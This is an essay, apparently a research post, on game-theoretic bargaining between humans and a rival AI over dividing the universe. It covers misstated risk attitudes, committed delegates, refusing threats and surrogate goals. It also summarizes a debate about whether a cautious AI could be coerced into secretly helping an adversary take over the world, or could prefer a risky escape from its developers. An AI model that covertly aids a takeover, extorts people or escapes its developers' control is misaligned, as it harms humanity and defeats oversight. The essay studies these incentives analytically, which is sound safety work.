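Humans, like an AI, could hide their attitude to resources. People who gain little from extra galaxies could claim to value each additional galaxy as much as the last, or they could appoint a negotiator that really does. This would be a kind of strategy-stealing, in which humans copy the AI's tolerance for risk without sharing its goals. Alternatively, they could keep their own preferences and refuse to give in to threats.

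### Claiming to value every galaxy equally

Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, studied two parties dividing a single good. Each can claim any utility function that is not risk-loving, and Nash's solution, applied to those claims, determines the split. Each party does best by claiming linear utility, whatever the other claims, so both claim it and split the good equally.

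*Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) gives an example in which the European Union and a country that wants to join negotiate a tariff. The country wants a high tariff and has square-root utility, while the EU wants a low one and has linear utility. If both are honest about their utility, the tariff is a third of the maximum. If the country claims linear utility, the tariff rises to half the maximum.

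The linear claim works because Nash's solution guarantees each party a minimum. Gómez (2003) explains in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility* that if failed talks leave both parties with nothing, each party gets at least half of the utility it claims it would get from the whole good. A party that claims linear utility is therefore guaranteed at least half of the good, while one that claims square-root utility is guaranteed only a quarter.

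In the contested launch, humans with square-root utility would raise their share from 36% to 50% by claiming linear utility. The AI could not respond with a similar exaggeration, because its utility is already linear. Gómez points out that these rules favour the more risk-averse party, since it has more room to exaggerate its tolerance for risk.

The humans get half only because the launch has even odds. If the AI would win with probability 0.6 and the humans with probability 0.2, the same claim would raise the humans' share from 19% to 30%. Their share would stay below half because the claim cancels the effect of their caution but not the effect of their lower chance of winning.

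The ban on risk-loving claims also matters. Gómez sees no reason why a party willing to lie would stop at claiming linear utility. Without the ban, no single claim is best, and a party with square-root utility facing one with linear utility could end up with anything from a quarter to half of the good. A party that can credibly commit first can choose the outcome it likes best. If both claim too much, a coin toss decides who gets everything under Gómez's procedure.

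In the dispute over space, excessive claims would lead to a launch. Suppose the humans claim that their utility is y^1.7, which would make a launch as good to them as a guaranteed 58% of the universe. The AI would give up as much as 60% to avoid a launch, so the humans would get between 58% and 60%. But the AI could claim that its utility is x⁵ and insist on at least 83%. If both made these claims, no division could satisfy them, because their minimum demands would add up to 141%.

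The two sides may also care which galaxies they get. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, considers parties who divide several goods and can misreport their utility functions. In one possible equilibrium, where neither party would change its report alone, the outcome is the same as if they had split every good equally and then traded at market prices. Such trade depends on which goods each party prefers, not on its attitude to risk.

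In the earlier example, humans prefer nearby galaxies and the AI does not care which it gets. If they started from an equal split and traded galaxies one for one, the humans would end up with half of the universe, all of it nearby. This outcome is not guaranteed, because Sobel also found other equilibria.

*Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2002) extends the result to parties who already own something and keep it if talks fail. In the corresponding equilibrium, each party gets what it would get by trading honestly from what it already owns. If the AI peacefully held 90% of all resources, the humans could not get half by lying about their attitude to risk.

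All of these models use a procedure that takes the reports at face value, but a rival AI would have no reason to do so. The forum post *Lying in negotiations* notes that a liar who knows an opponent's preferences can exploit that opponent if the opponent does not know the liar's. Humans may be in the opposite position from the liar, because an AI trained on much of what people have written could probably guess that most of them do not want a billion galaxies.

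### Sending a delegate that means it

Humans would not need to lie if they sent a delegate that actually values resources linearly. They could build an AI whose only goal is to get the largest possible human share, and let it decide whether to accept a deal or launch. The general idea is that a player can commit to a course of action by giving an agent irreversible instructions. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* traces this idea to Schelling's work, beginning with *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956).

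This delegate would consider the launch as good as a sure 40%, so it would settle with the AI at half each. If talks failed, however, the humans would face a gamble that they themselves value no more than a sure 16%. Suppose the talks would never fail if the humans bargained with their own preferences, but would fail with probability f if they sent the delegate. Square-root humans would then have an expected utility of

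0.71(1 − f) + 0.4f

with the delegate, compared with 0.6 without it. They should send it only if f is below about 35%.

| Humans' utility | Share without the delegate | Share if the delegate succeeds | Highest acceptable chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| √y | 36% | 50% | 35% |
| 0.9(1 − e^(−100y)) + 0.1y | 4.7% | 50% | 10% |
| 1 − e^(−100y) | 4.5% | 50% | 1.8% |

Satiable humans have the least reason to send a bold delegate, even though they would gain the most galaxies by doing so. The delegate would bargain without their caution, but that caution makes them less likely to choose such a delegate. In *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen, 2020), each party chooses how tough to be, and more toughness always adds some risk of breakdown, so the more risk-averse party ends up with less.

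### When the AI would believe the delegate

The AI might test whether the humans would really let their delegate launch. It could offer 17% directly to the humans, who would rather accept than face a launch, even though their delegate would refuse. If they overruled the delegate, the AI would get 83%; otherwise the delegate would launch, an outcome worth 40% to the AI. The AI would do better to try this than to settle for half if it thought the humans were more than 23% likely to give in.

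*Commitments with Third Parties* finds that a delegate can help only if its principal can cut off contact with it or cut it off from the opponent. If everyone can keep talking, the principal does no better than by bargaining alone. Bester and Sákovics showed in 2001 that some of the benefit survives if renegotiation is costly. The humans would therefore have to make it difficult to overrule their delegate. This would be dangerous with a powerful AI, because they might be unable to correct it if they had misjudged its goals.

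The rival AI must also be able to see the delegate's goals. Otherwise, the humans would be tempted to present a bold delegate and secretly tell it to accept 17%. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, argues that under standard assumptions, contracts an opponent cannot observe do not work as commitments. One of these assumptions is that the principal and the agent have the same preferences over income and effort. Even developers struggle to tell whether an AI is cautious or only appears to be, so a rival might not believe their claims about a delegate's goals.

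A delegate could be tougher still if it valued failure more than its principal did. In *Strategic delegation in Nash bargaining*, Kirstein (2024) finds that the best contract pays the delegate a small share of any deal and a large reward if there is no deal. In the launch dispute, a delegate that considered failure as good as a sure 55% would negotiate 57.5% for the humans. But if the AI were slightly more optimistic about the launch and wanted at least 46%, no division would satisfy both it and the delegate.

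### When both sides commit

The linear AI could also send a delegate, such as a successor with convex utility, x². No division would be acceptable to both this successor and the humans' linear delegate, even though the original parties could have agreed on one. The delegates might still agree to toss a coin for the universe, but the humans, whose utility is the square root of their share, would value that toss only as much as a guaranteed quarter of the universe.

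In *Delegation and Threat in bargaining*, Segendorff (1996) studies two parties that both choose delegates with preferences different from their own. At least one party ends up worse off than if neither had delegated. If the delegates also decide what their side does when talks break down, both parties do worse, and they may do worse than if they had never bargained. Authority to launch is this kind of power, and the humans could withhold it from their delegate, but then the AI would have little reason to fear the delegate's refusal.

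In 2020, Konrad and Thum proposed a less drastic approach in which a party appoints a delegate whose preferences are uncertain, so the opponent has to worry about asking for too much. For instance, an AI that can make one final offer will raise it from just over 16% to just over 40% if it thinks there is at least a 55% chance that the humans' delegate values resources linearly. The humans would gain 24 percentage points without any launch, provided that the AI understood the odds and could not discover which kind of delegate it was facing.

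### Refusing threats

Humans could instead keep their preferences and adopt a policy of never giving in to threats. In the earlier example, the AI demands 70% instead of a peaceful, equal division. If it then commits to a contested launch should the humans refuse, square-root humans do better to give in, because a sure 30% has a utility of 0.55 to them and the launch has a utility of 0.40.

But a launch would also leave the AI worse off, so it would not make the threat if it were sure that the humans would refuse. An AI that had to carry out its threat would make it only if it thought there was more than a one in three chance that the humans would give in. Refusal can therefore be the humans' best policy to adopt in advance, even if refusing an actual threat would leave them worse off than giving in. Updateless decision theory generalizes this into the rule that an agent should follow the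 policy that looked best before it learned what situation it was in.

The policy is still a gamble, because the AI might not believe it. If, without the policy, the AI would always make the threat and the humans would always give in, refusing is better for square-root humans as long as the chance of a launch is below 52%. Satiable humans have almost no reason to refuse, since 50% of the universe is worth barely more to them than 30%. But if the AI tried to push them down to 1%, refusing would be better as long as the chance of a launch was below 61%.

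The policy also requires a way to tell threats from ordinary bargaining. One test is whether a party would still want to carry out the act if doing so could not influence anyone. By this test, an AI that says it will launch unless it gets 40% is just describing its alternative. If it says it will launch unless it gets 64%, it is making a threat, because it would rather accept 50% than launch.

Humans who insist on half are also making a threat by this test, since they would rather accept 36% than face a launch. Refusing threats therefore does not determine how to divide the range between the two sides' minimum demands, and both sides could sincerely refuse to be threatened and still end up fighting. To avoid this, they would also need a standard for what each is entitled to, such as an equal division or the resources each already controls peacefully.

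An AI could adopt the same policy and ignore a human threat to block its expansion unless it thought that people would block it anyway, perhaps because they disliked what it planned to build. If the AI commits to making threats before the humans commit to refusing them, their policy comes too late to deter it. Both sides therefore have a reason to commit early, before they know much about each other.

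### Making failed threats less harmful

Even if an agent has a good policy of refusing to give in to threats, others may sometimes carry them out. Tobias Baumann has suggested limiting the damage with surrogate goals, which are extra goals that an agent adopts so that others will threaten those instead of what it originally cared about.

For example, the humans could make their delegate treat destroying a particular lifeless star system as just as bad as destroying Earth. An AI could then extort the delegate by threatening the star system. If the AI carried out the threat, people would lose nothing they valued.

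For this to work, the delegate must respond to threats against the star system exactly as it would to threats against Earth. The AI must believe that it will, and find the star system at least as convenient a target. The delegate must also not start spending heavily to protect a worthless system. Even if all this works, the AI can still extract the same concessions as before.

A surrogate goal would not stop a contested launch, because the AI launches partly to win galaxies. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer's idea of a safe Pareto improvement is more useful in such cases. In a safe Pareto improvement, two parties change their delegates' instructions so that neither party does worse than under the old instructions, however the delegates would have acted under those. The parties don't have to agree on who would have won the original negotiation.

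In the launch dispute, the two sides could agree that if talks fail, they will toss a fair coin for the universe instead of launching. This would not change the deal they reach if talks succeed, but it would remove the risk of disaster if talks fail.

The delegates would have to bargain as if failure still led to a launch. Otherwise, two linear delegates would value the toss as much as an equal settlement, so neither would lose anything by letting the talks fail. Each side would therefore need to check that the other's delegate was following the new instructions. This arrangement would make conflict less destructive, but the humans' share in a successful negotiation would stay the same, so the AI would keep its bargaining advantage.

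### Whether caution invites threats

Thornley and MacAskill's proposal to train AIs to be satisfied by small payments led to an online exchange in 2026 about whether cautious agents are easy to threaten. A critic imagines a foreign adversary threatening to destroy such an AI's data centres and leave it with nothing unless it secretly helps the adversary take over the world. The adversary also promises to protect the AI and its resources forever if the takeover succeeds. The critic expects the AI to obey because it cares above all about avoiding catastrophe.

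Thornley replies that the AI's developers can also threaten to take away everything it has, and more credibly than the adversary can. They can watch the AI closely, they control its payments, and they can build a record of keeping their commitments. The adversary may not be able to tell whether the AI has obeyed, and the adversary's attack could fail. The threatening message might even be a test from the developers.

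A cautious AI's decision therefore depends mainly on how much its own choice changes the chance of catastrophe. Suppose that if the AI refuses, the adversary would destroy it with probability 20% and the developers would take everything with probability 1%. If it obeys, those probabilities are 10% and 60%. Assuming the two risks are independent, the AI has a 79% chance of keeping its resources if it refuses but only 36% if it obeys.

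Risk aversion also protects the AI from some kinds of manipulation. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 0.01, $500 gives the AI more than 99% of the utility it could ever get, so an adversary with little credibility cannot compensate by promising a galaxy. An AI that values resources linearly might betray its developers for a very small chance of a large enough prize.

### Catastrophes that nobody can mitigate

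The critic also considers an AI that wants blue paperclips and hates red ones. An adversary threatens to launch red paperclips into space and then destroy Earth, so that nobody can ever make blue ones.

Thornley compares two ratios to determine whether an AI that wants only to avoid an unmitigated catastrophe would obey the adversary. The adversary's ratio is the probability that it carries out the threat if the AI refuses, divided by the probability that it does so if the AI obeys. The developers' ratio is the probability that their efforts to mitigate the catastrophe fail if the AI obeys, divided by the probability that they fail if the AI refuses. The AI obeys if the adversary's ratio is higher.

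Suppose the adversary carries out the threat 10% of the time if the AI refuses and 2% of the time if it obeys, a ratio of 5. If mitigation fails 90% of the time when the AI obeys but only 10% of the time when it refuses, the developers' ratio is 9. The AI refuses because the developers' ratio is higher.

The critic objects that nobody could mitigate the destruction of Earth, whatever the AI did, so the developers' ratio would be about 1. The adversary could also control the AI with a very unlikely threat, because probabilities of 0.001% and 0.0002% still give a ratio of 5.

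Thornley suggests that developers could promise to pay an AI extra if it showed them evidence of a threat. This seems most useful if the AI can spend the money before the adversary acts, since there may be nobody left to pay it afterwards. He also suggests developers could make smaller threats of their own, such as to create a few red paperclips if they catch the AI working for an adversary. He is unsure whether developers would find this ethically acceptable.

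The critic also worries about the AI relying on developers, who might take away its resources by mistake or because of political changes. This risk accumulates over time, so the AI might eventually prefer a single risky escape. Thornley replies that the AI cares mostly about getting its next $400, which would take 40 days at $10 a day. If the daily risk of losing everything were 0.01%, the risk over those 40 days would be only 0.4%. Over 20 years it would be about 52%, but an AI with these preferences would hardly care about that.

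### A cautious side with no protector

In a dispute over space, humans and a human-aligned AI could not rely on most of Thornley's reasons for optimism. No better-informed protector would be watching them, and they could not dismiss a threat as a developer's test. The rival AI could probably see whether they had launched, so it could tie its response closely to what they did. People also care whether their home survives for centuries, so they could not ignore a danger that builds slowly.

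Humans should still compare how each choice changes the danger, because caution favors giving in only if that makes them safer. If giving in lowers the chance of losing Earth from 10% to 4%, satiable humans should give up galaxies they hardly want. But if the concession leaves them less able to defend themselves and raises the chance to 12%, they should refuse.

Humans could also give themselves some of the protection that developers would provide for an AI. Human groups could promise to rebuild any settlement destroyed because its people had refused a threat, but not one whose people had given in, which would give each group a reason to refuse. A backup settlement available in either case would make disaster less terrible, but would not reward refusal in the same way. Neither arrangement would help against a threat that could destroy all the human groups at once.

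In the last part of the exchange, the critic points out that a cautious AI might gamble for resources if they were useless until it had enough to win an all-out war. Thornley agrees that this would follow if winning were the only way to prevent catastrophe, but he thinks winning is unlikely to be the only way. Even a fairly small chance that resources could reduce the harm from the catastrophe would make the AI cautious again.

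A contest over space may be closer to the critic's case. Suppose people care only about keeping their home, and have a 95% chance of keeping it if they control at least half of the universe but only a 5% chance if they control less. They would refuse an offer of 36% and fight, because a contested launch would give them a 38% chance of both winning everything and keeping their home. The AI would do better to offer them half, since keeping the other half is still worth more to it than a launch.
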